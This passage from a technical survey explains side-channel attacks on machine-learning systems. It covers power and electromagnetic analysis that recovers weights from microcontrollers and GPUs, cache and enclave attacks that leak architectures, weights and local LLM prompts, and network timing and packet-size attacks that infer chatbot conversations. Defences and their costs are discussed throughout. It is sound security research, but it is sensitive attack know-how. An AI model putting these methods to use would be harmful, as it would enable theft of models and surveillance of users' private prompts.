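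| Candidate weight | Predicted Hamming weights | Correlation with the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | undefined |

For candidate 1, the predictions differ from their average by −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the measurements differ from theirs by −2.5, −2.5, −2.5 and 7.5. The products of these paired differences sum to 5, and the squares sum to 1 for the predictions and 75 for the measurements, so ρ = 5/√75 ≈ 0.58. Candidate 7 predicts the same signal every time, so its correlation is undefined. More varied inputs would solve that problem.

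More inputs would not distinguish a weight of 3 from a weight of 6, for the reason given in section one, but the bias can help. When the processor adds a bias of 1, the true weight of 3 gives totals of 4, 7, 10 and 16, whose binary forms contain 1, 3, 2 and 1 ones. A weight of 6 would give 7, 13, 19 and 31, which contain 3, 3, 3 and 5 ones. The counts for 6 have a correlation of −0.52 with the new measurements, so an attacker who knows that the bias is 1 can reject 6.

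An attacker who doesn't know the bias still can't distinguish the true values from a weight of 6 and a bias of 2, which would double every total and leave the bit counts unchanged. An attacker who chose 6 would then find −4 for the other weight and recover ReLU(6a − 4b + 2). This is the doubled neuron from section one, which is harmless as long as the next layer compensates. Floating-point formats usually avoid the ambiguity, because doubling a number changes its exponent bits.

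The attacker finds the weight on b by keeping 3 as the weight on a and recording runs in which b isn't zero. With a = 5 and b = 2, the partial sum is 15 before b's term is added. A weight of −2 changes the sum to 11, which flips one bit, while −3 would change it to 9, which flips two.

Working through the weights one at a time, in order, greatly reduces the number of tests. A 3-by-3 filter with 8-bit weights has 256 candidates for each of nine weights, or 2,304 tests in all, whereas testing every combination would take 2⁷² (almost 5 × 10²¹). However, a wrong weight makes the predictions for all later weights less accurate.

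Real measurements also make the correct candidate much harder to identify. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* reports a test on an FPGA with only one multiplying unit. The correct candidate had a correlation of about 0.79, and the best wrong one had about 0.77. The correct candidate stayed ahead only after roughly 20,000 traces.

### Weights and inputs on microcontrollers

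Batina and colleagues were the first to recover weights this way. Their networks used 32-bit floating-point numbers, each with a sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. The 8-bit microcontroller stores such a number as four separate bytes, so the researchers could attack each byte in turn. They considered weights between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01 and used 1,000 traces for each case.

In one attempt, the attack recovered a weight of 0.89 as 0.890625. A neural network can often tolerate such an error, though it would ruin an attack on a cryptographic key. The attacker had to know the inputs but did not need to choose them. The researchers opened the chip's package to get a better signal.

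The published plots show recovery of individual weights, such as 2.43, and of the layout of networks with up to three hidden layers. To recover a complete network, Batina and colleagues propose repeating the attack for each weight on the same traces. They also report recovering a weight of 2.453 from a more modern 32-bit microcontroller, using twice as many measurements. However, Kurian and colleagues list the attempt to extract weights from the 32-bit chip as unsuccessful, so the 8-bit result is better supported.

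The same calculation can be run in reverse to recover inputs from a single trace, as section one mentioned. The first layer multiplies each input by a different weight for each neuron, so Batina and colleagues cut the trace into one piece per multiplication and treated each piece as a separate trace. They needed at least 20 multiplications to recover an input reliably. Specialised chips have this weakness too. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues use emissions to recover inputs from the Edge TPU.

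An attacker can also use emissions to recover weights indirectly, by finding critical points (the inputs at which ReLU neurons switch on or off) and calculating the weights from them, as a later section explains.

### Weights on graphics processors

Before 2023, physical attacks on GPUs had recovered architectures but no weights. A GPU runs many threads (parallel streams of instructions) at once, and their schedule varies between runs, so the same multiplication can appear at a different moment in each trace. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023; published at USENIX Security 2025) recovered weights from two of Nvidia's small Jetson computers despite these problems.

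Their attacker knows the architecture, can open the victim's device and has an identical one for profiling. The researchers first examined the compiled GPU program to learn which partial sums it stores and how it represents numbers. They then recorded two sets of traces on the profiling device, one with a particular weight held constant and the other with it set at random. A statistical test for differences between the two sets showed them where to place the probe and when the GPU used the weight. They could then apply CPA to the victim's traces.

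The main target was a variant of EfficientNet, an image classifier. Horvath and colleagues recovered weights and biases from convolutional layers, and they also recovered weights from fully connected layers. The two devices required different amounts of work:

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integers |
| Inputs | Known | Chosen |
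| Time to record the traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align the traces | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Time to calculate each weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

These times are for a GPU that processes one image at a time. With 16 images at once, recording and aligning the traces took five days on the Orin Nano.

The time per weight matters most for a large model. At six minutes per weight, extracting a million weights would take more than 11 years on one machine. The work is easy to split between machines, so Horvath and colleagues think a well-funded attacker could extract moderately large models, but they are extrapolating from the layers they attacked. Qaiss and colleagues recalibrated *BarraCUDA* in 2026 for their simulations of full-model extraction, which a later section covers.

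### Tensor Cores

*BarraCUDA* attacked programs that use a GPU's general-purpose cores. Large networks usually run on Tensor Cores, units that multiply small matrices with a single instruction. *Kraken* extended the attack to these units in 2026, again on a Jetson Orin Nano. It targeted a network with two convolutional layers, each with 32 filters of nine 8-bit weights. The attack recovered all 288 weights of the first layer and did not attempt the second. It relied on knowing the layer's structure and on the chosen inputs described in section two, which isolate one weight at a time.

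Much of the improvement came from a better leakage model. GPU threads run in groups of 32, called warps. *BarraCUDA* predicted the signal of one thread and treated the others as noise. In *Kraken*'s target, though, a single instruction multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs, so all 16 results contain information about it. The warp-level attack adds their predicted signals together:

P = HD(old sum₁, new sum₁) + … + HD(old sum₁₆, new sum₁₆)

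Here HD is the Hamming distance. *Kraken* gives two figures for the average number of traces this attack needs, 300,000 and 100,000. Both are far below the millions that *BarraCUDA* required, even though the GPU was running at a higher clock speed.

A convolutional layer also uses the same weight at several moments, because its filter slides across the image. *Kraken*'s higher-order attack combines the measurements from these moments. For two moments x and y, it adds the predictions and correlates the total with (tₓ + t_y)², the square of the summed measurements. With three moments combined, the correct value of one weight became the top candidate after about 10,000 traces. Probe position still mattered more than the number of moments combined.

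### A metre away, through glass

In the distant-antenna experiment introduced in section two, Horvath and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small public language model, on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. The model makes one pass through its layers for every token (a word or part of a word) that it generates. Each pass is separately visible in the recording without any statistics, so an observer can count the tokens in an answer.

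Weights were far harder to recover. The experiment targeted only three, the eighth weight in each of the three matrices that the first layer applies to the text. It assumed that the attacker already knew the first seven weights in each matrix, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth. The antenna, a metre away, recorded 500 traces for each of 4,000 inputs, or 2 million in total. The correct value ranked first for one matrix, fifth for another and twelfth for the last.

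The attack recovered one weight and narrowed two others to a short list. An attacker who didn't know the first seven weights might have to test up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) candidates for each weight. They would also have to hold the rest of the sum constant, which is difficult because a language model's embeddings are fixed. *Kraken* presents the result as proof that weights leak at this distance, but says exploiting the leak isn't yet practical.

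### When parallel work hides the signal

Parallel hardware can make a weight easier or harder to recover, depending on what the parallel units share. In *Kraken*, the units shared a weight and processed different inputs, so each one added to the signal. *Influence of Parallelism* studied units that receive the same input but hold different weights. An attacker who measures the whole chip to recover one of those weights has to treat the activity of all the other units as noise.

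In simulations with no other noise, wrong candidates scored higher than the correct one once about 15 units worked in parallel. On a real FPGA, this happened with only about eight units, even with 100,000 traces. The first product was a poor target even with a single unit, because the signal from loading the next input masked it, so the researchers had to recover the first two weights together by testing 65,536 pairs.

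These limits apply to measurements of the whole chip. On this FPGA, the local probe mentioned in section two would have to isolate about four units or fewer. Commercial accelerators often have far more than eight units, so an attack that succeeds with a simple power measurement on a sequential microcontroller may fail completely on one of these accelerators.

### Defences and their costs

Shuffling randomizes the order of independent operations in every run. A network's layers have to run in sequence, but the multiplications within a layer can run in any order. If a chip shuffles 16 multiplications, each one occurs at its usual moment in only one of every 16 runs on average. The other runs add noise, so the attacker needs many more traces.

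Masking combines each sensitive value with a fresh random number. For example, a chip could flip the bits of a partial sum wherever a random mask contains a 1. The mask 00001111 would turn the partial sum 00001111 into 00000000, and the mask 11110000 would turn it into 11111111. Over many runs, the number of 1 bits in the stored value no longer depends on the partial sum, so ordinary CPA finds no correlation. An attacker may still succeed by combining several points in the trace. Cryptographers developed these higher-order attacks to defeat masking, whereas *Kraken* uses them only to reduce the number of traces needed.

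Both defences take extra time and chip space. They need a good source of random numbers, which Batina and colleagues describe as typically very expensive. Masking also requires special versions of multiplication and addition that keep track of the mask, and full protection needs a new mask for every neuron in every run. Batina and colleagues warn of a substantial loss of speed. To hide the activation functions, they suggest versions that always take the same time, but these are also slower. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) deals with adding side-channel protection to Edge TPUs, which are commercial accelerators.

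An owner who only wants to hide the architecture has other options. Maia and colleagues inserted extra steps whose results the network never used. Their classifier identified these steps correctly but couldn't distinguish decoys from real steps, so the recovered architecture was wrong. The decoys add a delay that grows with their number and size. Running other work on the GPU also helped, and accuracy fell below 50% when that work took up nearly half of the GPU's capacity, but this uses more power and may shorten the life of the hardware. Accepting only small batches of images, where the application allows it, adds less overhead and works because the signal never becomes steady enough for their sensor.

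Metal shielding would stop the distant-antenna attack in *Kraken*, but it offers little protection against someone who can open the device. When Horvath and colleagues reported the *BarraCUDA* attack to Nvidia, the company acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines on preventing physical access. That advice is practical for a server in a locked room, but not for a camera or drone that the attacker has bought.

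## Caches and other shared hardware

A locked server room stops an attacker from attaching probes, but the attacker may still be able to run software on the same machine as the victim. In the cloud, different customers' programs may share a machine, and on a personal computer any installed app runs alongside everything else. The operating system stops these programs from reading one another's memory, but they still compete for the same cache and draw on the same power supply.

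### Hits and misses

A cache holds copies of recently used data and instructions on the processor chip, and the processor checks it first. On a hit, the data is there and the processor can continue almost immediately, while on a miss it has to fetch the data from main memory outside the chip, which takes roughly ten times as long. Any program can tell a hit from a miss by timing its own memory accesses. Caches handle memory in small, fixed-size blocks called lines. On many processors, all the cores share one large last-level cache, so a program on one core can affect the speed of a program on another.

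Flush+Reload requires the attacker and the victim to share memory. This often happens when two programs use the same software library, because the operating system keeps only one copy. The attacker removes a line of the shared memory from the cache, waits briefly, then times a read of that line. A fast read means the victim used the line during the wait, which brought it back into the cache.

Prime+Probe requires only a shared cache. Each line of memory can occupy only a few places in the cache, together called a set. The attacker fills one set with their own data, waits, and reads the data again. Here, a slow read means that the victim used a line from the same set and pushed out some of the attacker's data.

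Flush+Reload is more precise than Prime+Probe because it identifies a single cache line, whereas Prime+Probe identifies only a set, which many lines share. Yan and colleagues also found Prime+Probe much noisier, mainly because the processor doesn't always discard the data that the attacker expects. However, Flush+Reload requires shared memory, and separate cloud customers share memory only if the provider merges identical pages (blocks of memory) to save space. Most providers have turned this feature off for security, so Prime+Probe is more practical there.

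Both techniques show which addresses the victim used and when, but not what was stored there. A secret can leak this way only if it affects the addresses or the timing. A network's architecture affects both, but its weights usually affect neither.

### Cache Telepathy

Large matrices don't fit in a cache, so mathematical libraries cut them into blocks and multiply one block at a time. In *Cache Telepathy*, Yan and colleagues used the number of blocks to work out the size of each matrix. Their main target was OpenBLAS, an open-source library that multiplies an m-by-k matrix by a k-by-n matrix in three nested loops. The three dimensions determine how often each loop repeats. Inside the loops, two functions copy blocks into position and a third multiplies them. The attacker checks one line of code in each copying function every 2,000 processor cycles and counts the calls.

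The count gives each dimension only to the nearest block. To get closer, the attacker uses the fact that OpenBLAS divides the remainder evenly between the last two blocks, which therefore take less time. If there are N blocks along the first dimension and a normal block has P rows, then

m = (N − 2) × P + 2 × (t_small / t_normal) × P

where t_small and t_normal are the times for the last block and a normal one. On the researchers' machine P was 512. Suppose the attacker counts five blocks and the last takes three quarters of the normal time. Then m is 3 × 512 + 2 × 0.75 × 512 = 2,304. If m is no more than 2 × 512, there is no suitable full block for comparison, and the attacker learns only a range.

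The next step is to turn matrix dimensions into hyperparameters. For a convolutional layer, the software typically stretches each filter into one row of a matrix, so the number of rows is the number of filters. Each row has a length of

k = D × R²

where D is the number of filters in the previous layer and R is the width of a square filter. If D is 64 and k is 576, then R is √(576/64) = 3. The same rule can turn a range into a single value. In one layer of ResNet-50, the attack placed k between 68 and 384 and estimated D as 118. If the two layers are directly connected, k must be 118 times a perfect square. Only 118 × 1 falls within the range, so the filter is one pixel wide.

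The attack can also identify some features from activity outside the multiplications. When a network adds the outputs of two earlier layers, the pause before the next multiplication is longer. Sigmoid and tanh call a standard mathematics library that ReLU doesn't need. The attack can't distinguish a pooling layer from a filter that moves several pixels at a time, or a 2-by-4 filter from a 1-by-8 one.

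Yan and colleagues counted the architectures that remained possible after each version of the attack. They repeated the experiment with MKL, Intel's own mathematical library, whose source code is secret:

| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | More than 5.4 × 10¹² | More than 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| OpenBLAS, either technique | 16 | 512 |
| MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

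The starting figure for VGG-16 is far below the 10³⁵ in section one, which comes from Yan and colleagues' 2018 preprint. The preprint counted every layer, whereas the final 2020 version counted only the five layers that differ from one another. The size of a reduction in search space therefore depends on how researchers define the space, which matters when they use the reduction to measure success.

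MKL processes small matrices by a different method, which Prime+Probe is too noisy to follow. As the last row of the table shows, an attacker without shared memory would therefore have far too many ResNet-50 candidates to train. Even a short list is expensive, because the attacker has to train each candidate to find the best one. Yan and colleagues estimate the cost at about $2,000 for 16 candidates, $74,000 for 512 and more than $884,000 for 6,144, assuming two days per network on a GPU that costs $3 an hour.

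The experiment was also easier than an attack in a public cloud. The attacker and victim were two programs running under the same operating system on a four-core workstation, and the victim used one core. Yan and colleagues cite earlier work on getting onto a victim's machine in a cloud, but their experiment began with the attacker already there.

### DeepRecon

In a second cache attack from the same year, Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018, *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*) monitored the machine-learning framework TensorFlow instead of the mathematical library beneath it. TensorFlow calls a different function for each kind of step, such as a convolution, a ReLU or a pooling step. Their attack, DeepRecon, uses Flush+Reload on ten of these functions and records the order of the calls. It sends no queries and needs to observe only one run. On average, its counts were off by 1.1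 out of 62 steps for VGG-19 and 2.3 out of 173 for ResNet-50.

DeepRecon detects pooling layers and activation functions directly, but it doesn't reveal how many neurons or filters a layer has. Cache Telepathy reveals those sizes, but only if the multiplications run on the processor whose cache the attacker shares. DeepRecon can work even when a GPU does the arithmetic, because the main processor still calls the functions, but it requires shared memory.

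Hong and colleagues also checked whether their method could recover weights or inputs. They changed both while recording which lines of TensorFlow's code ran, and found that the matrix multiplications followed the same path through the code every time. They suggested that this is a general limit of cache attacks that monitor a program's instructions.

Both attacks are now mainly of historical interest. They targeted software from around 2018, including a pre-release of TensorFlow 1.9, and image classifiers whose designs were already public. Newer attacks have extracted more by looking for parts of a model where the address or the timing does depend on a secret value.

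### Prompts and answers from a local language model

A language model's embedding table has a row of numbers for each token, and the model looks up the row for every token it processes. The row's address depends on the token, so an attacker who sees which row has entered the cache knows which token the model has just processed. The model also takes each token it generates as input, so the lookups expose answers as well as prompts.

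In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) exploited this with an ordinary app on the victim's computer that applies Flush+Reload to the table. The memory is shared because most programs for running local models map the model file directly into memory, so another program that opens the same file shares the same physical copy. The attack recovers no weights, but an attacker who can open the file can already read them.

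A model generates its answer one token at a time, so the order of the cache hits gives the order of the answer's tokens. It processes the prompt's tokens together, so the attacker recovers them out of order. Both recordings also miss some tokens and include false ones. The researchers trained one language model to repair the answer, using the regular timing of generation to find the errors. They trained another to put the prompt in order, using the repaired answer as a guide.

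In tests on five models, the recovered answers were on average 94.8% similar to the originals, measured character by character, and the recovered prompts were 82.7% similar. Long prompts were much harder to recover. In the worst case, with prompts of about 200 tokens, similarity fell to 32.2%.

The scores for similarity of meaning are better, at 98.7% for answers and 98.0% for prompts, but the prompt score is only partly due to the cache. In a separate test, a model that guessed the prompt from the recovered answer alone scored 91.5%, compared with 96.9% when it also had the tokens from the cache. The cache data improved the exact wording more, raising character similarity from 55.2% to 76.2%, which matters more to anyone who wants names or numbers from a private document.

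The attack worked on all ten programs tested when the model ran on the main processor, and on nine of them when a GPU did most of the work. Those nine leave the embedding table to the main processor. The exception, Hugging Face's Transformers, moves it to the GPU, whose memory this technique can't observe. (The prompt caches that online services share between customers are a different target, which remote users probe through response times.)

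### A malicious operating system

Every attacker described so far has been an ordinary user. A stronger attacker controls the operating system and can normally read any program's memory. Secure enclaves are designed to stop this attacker. Intel's version, SGX, encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's administrator can't read it.

The operating system still decides when the enclave runs, and it manages the enclave's memory in pages of 4,096 bytes. In a controlled-channel attack, it can interrupt the enclave after every instruction and check which pages that instruction used. This gives a complete record without the noise of a cache attack, though it can't distinguish addresses within a page.

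*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) used such records to recover weights. The leak comes from the exponential function, which sigmoid and tanh both use. SGX's standard library has separate code in this function for very large, moderate and very small inputs. The record shows which code ran, and therefore roughly how large the neuron's total was. An attacker can change the model's input gradually until the code switches, at which point the total equals a known constant.

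Suppose the neuron from section one passed its total, 3a − 2b + 1, to an exponential function instead of ReLU, and that the code switched at totals of 1 and 88 (round numbers for illustration). An attacker could recover the weights and bias without seeing the model's output. With b = 0, the attacker finds the switches at a = 0 and a = 29. The total rose by 87 while a rose by 29, so the weight on a is 87/29 = 3. The total was 1 when both inputs were 0, so the bias is 1. With a = 0 instead, the second switch comes at b = −43.5, so the weight on b is 87/−43.5 = −2.

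The researchers attacked a small network with 11 inputs, running in an enclave on TensorFlow Microlite, a framework for small devices. They recovered every weight and bias in the first layer. After an initial calibration, about 20 runs per weight gave an average error below 1%, and 55 runs gave more than five correct decimal places. In deeper layers, they could recover only some parameters, and only under specific conditions.

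Spielman and colleagues compare this with an earlier attack that needed about 100 queries per parameter. The earlier attacker was a customer who saw only the model's answers, while theirs controls the whole machine, can choose the inputs and knows both the code and the architecture. The lower number of queries therefore doesn't show that their method is better. The result matters more as a warning to owners who rely on enclaves, since Intel leaves it to developers to prevent leaks through memory access.

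### Zeros in Intel's matrix unit

Some recent Intel server processors include Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a unit for multiplying matrices. In *THOR*, Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found that AMX works faster when the matrices contain zeros. A program with 1,000 multiplications took an average of 54,005 cycles when a matrix had no zeros, 45,953 when half its entries were zero and 38,747 when all of them were.

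An attacker can use this to find out which weights are zero. Changing an input from zero to a nonzero value slows the calculation only if its weight is nonzero. The attacker sends a random pattern of zero and nonzero inputs, then the opposite pattern, and notes which took longer. Inputs with nonzero weights are more often nonzero in the slower patterns. The attacker needs an account on the same server and permission to query the model, but does not need special privileges, a shared cache or useful output from the model.

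After 50 minutes, the researchers had correctly identified all the zeros among 64 weights. After five minutes they were right about 60% of the time, which isn't much better than tossing a coin. The target network had a single layer, so they didn't have to separate one layer's time from the rest. Even at the same speed, a larger model with a million weights would take about a year and a half. The attacker would then know which weights were zero, but not the values of the others.

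### Power readings without a probe

Software can also read power sensors built into the hardware. Intel processors have a feature called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit), which estimates their energy use so that the operating system can manage it. After researchers showed that these readings leak secrets, Linux restricted them to administrators. *DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) found that a program could still read them from inside a Docker container, an isolated environment in which cloud customers run their software.

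The readings arrive only 1,000 times a second, compared with at least 47,000 for the magnetic sensor that Maia and colleagues held beside a GPU's power cable. At the lower rate, the boundaries between layers aren't visible. *DeepTheft* therefore relies on profiling, using classifiers trained on 50,000 traces from 10,000 architectures. The classifiers label each moment with a layer type and estimate most hyperparameters. The number of filters has too many possible values for a classifier, so *DeepTheft* estimates each layer's total computation from that layer's part of the trace and works backwards to the number of filters.

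In tests on 1,152 architectures outside the training set, the attack recovered the sequence of layers with 99.75% accuracy, using one trace for each attempt. Its hyperparameter predictions scored 99.60% on a measure that combines precision and recall. The attack performed similarly when it instead used the processor's changing clock frequency, which any user could read on the Linux server in the test. It doesn't recover weights.

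In *MERCURY*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2023) built the sensor themselves. They study a cloud where two customers use separate parts of one FPGA. Both parts share a power supply, and the voltage dips when the victim's circuits work harder. The attacker's part contains a chain of small delays. A signal travels a shorter distance along the chain when the voltage is low, so that distance serves as a power measurement.

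In *MERCURY*, the victim ran NVDLA, an accelerator design published by Nvidia. After profiling 160 random networks, the attacker needed one trace to recover an architecture, with an error rate below 1%. This test appears easier than the one in *DeepTheft*, because the training and test traces came from the same networks. A script also started the sensor and the victim's model together, whereas a real attacker would have to detect when a run starts. *MERCURY* leaves recovering weights remotely to future work.

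### What each attack needs

| Attack | Privilege | Shared with the victim | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cache Telepathy* | Ordinary user | The last-level cache, plus the library's memory for Flush+Reload | OpenBLAS and Intel MKL, with Keras and Theano on Ubuntu |
| DeepRecon | Ordinary user | The cache and the framework's memory | TensorFlow 1.9.0-rc0 on Ubuntu 16.04 |
| *I Know What You Said* | Ordinary user who can read the model file | The cache and the model file's memory | llama.cpp and nine other programs on Ubuntu 22.04 |
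| *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* | Administrator | The whole machine, apart from the enclave's encrypted memory | TensorFlow Microlite in Intel SGX |
| *THOR* | Ordinary user who can query the model | The server, but not necessarily a cache | Intel Xeon Gold 5420+ with Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.4 |
| *DeepTheft* | User of a container | The processor | Docker 20.10.18 |
| *MERCURY* | Customer with their own circuit | The FPGA and its power supply | NVDLA |

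Turning off page merging removes the memory shared between cloud customers that Flush+Reload needs, but it does not stop Prime+Probe. On a personal computer, the model file is a separate source of shared memory. Programs can load a private copy instead, but Gao, Hu and colleagues found that this increased llama.cpp's loading time by 17% and used nearly a third more memory when several copies of the model ran at once. They prefer to let only approved programs share the file's memory, which local frameworks did not yet support.

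Partitioning the last-level cache stops both techniques at that level, because the attacker and victim no longer compete for the same space. Intel offers partitioning on its server processors, but the consumer processors on which people run local language models typically lack it.

Decoys mislead the attacker while leaving the cache shared. Hong and colleagues ran a tiny second network alongside ResNet-50, which raised DeepRecon's errors from about 3 to between 1,282 and 2,211. The decoy made the model 33 to 47% slower, adding what they describe as only six to eight seconds to a run that normally took 18.

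None of these measures protects an enclave from its own operating system. The remedy is to write activation functions that use the same code and the same memory for every input, as cryptographic libraries do for secret keys. For AMX, Dizani and colleagues propose keeping the unit always active, since the timing differences were significant only after it had been idle. This would increase power use by 2.6 to 12.3%.

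The attack in *DeepTheft* depends on a permission that the owner of the system can withdraw. The researchers reported the problem to Docker in July 2023, and Docker's security team acknowledged it and scheduled a fix. Blocking the energy readings doesn't hide the clock frequency, so an administrator would have to restrict access to that too.

Renting a whole server or FPGA prevents co-location with other customers, but it doesn't protect against a provider who controls the operating system or against a malicious app that the victim has installed.

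## Response times and traffic observed over a network

An attacker can measure the timing and size of a service's responses over a network without attaching a probe to the victim's machine or running a program on it. An eavesdropper, such as an internet provider or someone on the same wireless network, records the size and arrival time of the victim's encrypted packets. An ordinary customer can't see other customers' traffic but can time the replies to their own requests, and those times may depend on what others have recently sent.

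Both attackers mostly learn about users' text. Remote timing has also revealed a few facts about models' architectures, but none of the studies below recovered any of a model's weights.

### Easy text arrives faster

Speculative decoding lets a language model produce more than one token per pass. A small model first guesses several tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in a single pass, keeps those before the first mistake, and continues from there. Predictable text therefore arrives faster, because more of the guesses are right. If the small model guesses four tokens at a time and each round takes 50 milliseconds, the service produces 80 tokens a second when every guess is right, but only 20 when the first guess is always wrong, since each round then yields one token.

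Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, were the first to exploit this. They found that the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 answered easy and hard requests equally fast, whereas the April 2024 release of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy ones twice as fast as hard ones. They then tested whether an eavesdropper could tell if a user had asked for the first 50 numbers or for 50 random numbers. A classifier trained on 500 queries was right 94.7% of the time on GPT-3.5, the least vulnerable of the OpenAI models they tested.

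Choosing between two known prompts is easy. On the ChatGPT website, Carlini and Nasr used delays and packet sizes to distinguish medical questions from programming questions, with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. That accuracy would be too low to pick out rare conversations. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time on both topics, and only 100 of 10,000 conversations are medical. It would flag 80 medical conversations and 1,980 others as medical, so fewer than 4% of its flags would be correct.

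These models are now old, and some of the timing patterns changed during the study. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5 did no better than random guessing after about a month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. The patterns for two Claude 3 models stayed stable over the same period, but an attacker may still have to repeat the profiling regularly.

### Packet sizes are steadier than timing

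Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each piece of text as soon as it is ready. Encryption adds a fixed number of bytes to each piece, so packet size still depends on how much text the packet contains. If the service guesses tokens ahead and several guesses in a row are correct, it may send those tokens together in one larger packet.

Carlini and Nasr needed packet sizes as well as timing to attack Claude 3 Opus. With timing alone, they correctly identified which of two prompts had been sent only 60% of the time, because the server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. Each token came in a wrapper of about 150 bytes, so they could infer the number of tokens in a packet from its size. After correcting for the number of tokens, they identified the prompt every time.

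*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) compared the two signals directly. A client sent one of 50 medical questions to a server more than 1,500 miles away that ran Llama 3 8B with speculative decoding. The eavesdropper had trained on 30 recordings of each question. Random guessing would identify the question 2% of the time.

| Signal | No extra load | Simulated heavy load |
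|---|---|---|
| Packet sizes | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Time between packets | 14.4% | 6.4% |

The second column comes from simulated delays, which by design leave packet sizes unchanged. The first column shows the attack's best results, obtained when the model's answers varied little from run to run. At a more random setting, accuracy with packet sizes fell to 24%. The eavesdropper also knew the exact wording of all 50 questions. In separate tests of three other speculation methods, rephrasing the questions reduced the best accuracy to between 19% and 40%.

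### Whisper Leak and rare conversations

The *Whisper Leak* attack from section one doesn't depend on speculative decoding. McDonald and Bar Or sent each model 100 phrasings of the money-laundering question, 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They tested the classifiers on 20 phrasings left out of training. The classifiers again did better with packet sizes than with timing. On the same combined measure of precision and recall as before, one classifier for GPT-4o mini scored 98.3% with sizes alone and 75.4% with timing alone.

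Almost half of the collected conversations were about money laundering, but the paper projects its results to traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target conversation. The collection is too small to establish the very low false-alarm rate this projection needs. For four models, the projected precision is 10.5% when the classifier catches half of the target conversations. One false alarm among 2,343 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the collection, would produce this figure. For each target conversation in the traffic, the eavesdropper would on average flag 0.5 conversations correctly and 10,000/2,343, or about 4.3, wrongly.

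The projected precision of 100% for other models therefore probably means that the classifier made no false alarms in a test of about that size. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.13%. At that rate, an eavesdropper who caught 20% of the target conversations would have a precision of about 1.5%. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about the projections. However, they found that classifiers kept improving with more training data, so a well-funded eavesdropper might do better than they did.

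### Shared prompt caches

A language model has to process the whole prompt before it generates its first token. Many services save the intermediate results and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text, called a prefix. This store is separate from the processor caches in section four. A prompt with a stored prefix takes less processing, so its first token arrives sooner.

If customers share the cache, one customer can test guesses about another's prompt. Suppose a clinic's prompts always begin with the same long template, followed by a patient's name and diagnosis. An attacker who knows the template can try different names and look for an unusually fast reply.

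Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers for prompt caches shared between customers in September and October 2024. They sent a random prompt of 5,000 tokens from one account, then a prompt with the same first 95% from another. They compared 250 response times for these second prompts with 250 for entirely new prompts. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. After the researchers reported the problem, at least five providers made changes.

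An auditor can use 250 timings of each kind to show that a cache exists, but classifying a single request is harder. For most of the services with caching, the average precision for recognizing a request from the shared-prefix group was around 0.8, and it fell to chance as the prompts or the shared prefixes became shorter.

Gu and colleagues also tried to detect one additional cached token but could not do so reliably. An attacker would need this ability to reconstruct a prompt token by token. Repeating the measurement is difficult because each guess is also cached, so a second reply may be fast only because the attacker has already sent the same text.

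Other researchers have reported more success. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists two attacks with success rates of 89 to 99%. They needed roughly 113 to 306 requests per token, which would be 11,300 to 30,600 requests for a 100-token prompt. Gu and colleagues note that one of these attacks ran locally, without network delays, and had to clear the cache between measurements.

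### What timing reveals about the network

The audit also revealed an architectural detail that OpenAI had not published. Language models typically use a design called the transformer, which comes in several forms. In a decoder-only transformer, the results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the service can reuse the results for a prefix whatever text follows. In an encoder, the results for each token depend on the whole text, so changing the ending also changes the results for the beginning.

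Gu and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, returned results faster when a prompt began like an earlier one but ended differently. They confirmed that the outputs differed, so the service was not returning a stored answer. If the model is a transformer, it must therefore be decoder-only. This narrows down the type of architecture but does not reveal the number or size of the layers.

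Total response time can roughly indicate a model's depth, because its layers run one after another. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) presents an attack called NightVision that uses this relationship. The attacker times models of known depth on inputs of different lengths, learns how depth affects the time, and applies the result to the target. NightVision then calculates the number of parameters from the estimated depth and layer width. This step assumes a design like that of Meta's Llama models, and the paper describes the result as accurate at least to within an order of magnitude. Timing a model on different hardware requires an extension of the method.

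Speculative decoding can also expose the owner's data. One method, REST, takes its guesses from a store of existing text instead of a small model. When several tokens arrive together, a customer can infer that the store contains that sequence. Wei and colleagues recovered about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours from a store of 120,000 conversations. This would be a serious leak if the store held private conversations, but it would reveal nothing about the model's weights.

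### How load changes the number of samples

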